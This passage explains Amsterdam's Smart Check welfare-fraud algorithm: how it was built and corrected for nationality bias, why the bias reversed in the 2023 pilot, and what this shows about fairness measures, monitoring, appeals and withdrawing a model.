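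### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a correction on live cases and let outsiders examine the results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives a technical analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. That year, it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could use such an algorithm fairly.

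When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's decision, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

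The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what produced a score. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy", a standard the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will predict far more problems than occur in practice.

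Lighthouse's figures for the original model show the same kind of conflict as the COMPAS dispute.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |

The model was much more likely to flag applicants who had done nothing wrong if they weren't Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong more often about the Dutch ones. The figures also imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation according to the labels, so these can't have been typical applicants.

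The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do. The model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality, while the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied them. One possible reason is that it learned from the results of investigations. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker evidence, more of those investigations would find nothing, and the model would learn to flag Dutch applicants less often. This is a conjecture, but it shows how a human bias against a group could become a model bias in its favour.

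### The chosen measure and the correction

Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged (the last row of the table), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Under the first model, this share was about 30% higher for non-Dutch than for Dutch applicants, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for people with a Western one.

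The city's measure can hide unequal risks to innocent people because it divides by everyone in the group, including people who had made errors. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of each group, but 80% of one group and 50% of the other have done nothing wrong. An innocent person's risk of being flagged is then 12.5% in the first group and 20% in the second, but the city's measure would be 10% for both.

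To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality, as in the four-cell example. It gave cases that deserved investigation more weight if the person had a Western nationality and less if they had a non-Western one, and did the reverse for cases that didn't deserve investigation. In testing, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

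The correction did not help everyone. The difference between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, objected that equal results by nationality could still hide unfairness to, for example, migrant women.

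A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop age and some other features. In March 2022, the council called for the whole project to end, arguing that checking every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### The pilot

In 2023, the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the model too much.

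The bias had now reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than the old process and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved flagging. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He wanted about another year to improve it, but the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

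It is well documented that the measured bias changed direction, but not why. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, since the model had learned from data in which problems were far more common. This could explain why the model flagged so many people. But everyone faced the same cut-off, so a low cut-off doesn't by itself explain the change in direction.

The applicants may also have changed. The earlier test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, during the pandemic, and the pilot took place more than a year later. The size of the correction made by reweighting depends on the old data. If the nationality groups differed less among the new applicants, the same correction would have been too large. That might explain the reversal for nationality, but not the one for sex, because the city had not corrected for sex. The model went from being 14% more likely to wrongly flag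 men to being 22% more likely to wrongly flag women.

Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women. That difference of 2.2 percentage points is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 3.1 points. If both rates were twice as high, the difference would be just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

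Finally, different people may have judged the applications differently. In the earlier test, experts rechecked flagged applications with no consequences for anyone, while in the pilot, staff handled live cases. If the staff were stricter or more lenient with some applicants, the number of "wrong" flags would change even if the model behaved as before. The city also couldn't fully reproduce its earlier data and results when Lighthouse asked it to rerun the analysis, so small differences between the tests deserve little weight.

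### Improving several measures at once

Lighthouse draws a broader lesson from Amsterdam, that reducing bias on one measure "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The impossibility results don't support a claim that strong. They show that an imperfect model can't make all the main measures equal when groups have different base rates, but not that every improvement on one measure makes another worse.

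As a counterexample, suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 200 people in A and 100 in B deserve investigation. The original model flags 60% of those people in each group. The developer then adds better information about group A, which halves the number of innocent people flagged in that group and changes nothing else.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B | Gap before | Gap after |
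|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 28% | 20% | 9.6% | 18.4 points | 10.4 points |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 4% | 16 points | 6 points |
| Wrong among those flagged | 57% | 40% | 37.5% | 19.6 points | 2.5 points |

All three gaps shrink, and nobody is worse off. The gaps can't all reach zero, but the original model was far from the point where the theorem requires a trade-off between them.

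In Amsterdam, the measures of bias gave opposite results from the start. Reweighting added no information about applicants, so moving scores up or down narrowed one gap and widened another. But a model that found more of the real problems among Dutch applicants, without flagging more innocent people, would have narrowed the gap in how often flags were wrong and left the false positive rates unchanged. The correction for nationality also made parents' position worse, but this was not mathematically inevitable either.

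### Monitoring, appeals and withdrawal

Amsterdam discovered the reversal because it kept measuring after launch. It had decided in advance to judge the pilot on whether the model was unbiased and whether it outperformed the caseworkers. An organisation can count how many people a model flags in each group from the first day, but it can measure error rates only after investigations and random checks.

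Bias takes longer to detect in a system that handles few cases. With the rates assumed above, Amsterdam would have needed about 3,100 applications, twice as many as it had, before a 22% difference between women and men exceeded the margin of error. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If a city tests eight unrelated characteristics at the usual 5% standard, a perfectly fair model will fail at least one test about a third of the time. It helps to decide beforehand how large a gap must be, and how long it must last, to lead to a correction or a shutdown.

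Appeals can correct individual mistakes that monitoring misses, but the Pulitzer Center reports that systems like these generally give people few ways to challenge or even understand a decision. People also have to notice an error before they can appeal. A person under investigation will probably notice, but a patient whose score was too low may never know that a higher one would have brought help sooner. A count of successful appeals is a poor measure of bias because people may not notice errors, and the groups with the least time, money or trust in officials may appeal least.

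Even a successful appeal may leave the system unchanged. In 1984, a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a single mother, after a neighbour who worked at the office secretly watched her home. She won in court, but Dutch policy still gave investigators wide powers over people's private lives.

Colorado has shifted from preventing algorithmic bias to informing the people affected. Its original AI law required companies to guard against unintended discrimination. The company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado has since replaced the law, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*. Companies will have to tell people that AI was involved in a decision and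 explain its role, but they won't have to audit the system, according to Yellow Scene. An explanation can help someone contest a decision, but it can't show them whether the model makes the same mistake about others like them.

When correction fails, an organisation can withdraw the model, as Amsterdam did. DWP kept its advances model running while planning to retrain it. Withdrawal stops the model's errors but brings back whatever the model replaced. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a choice, with its own bias. The city promised a report on bias in its human decisions but has postponed it several times.
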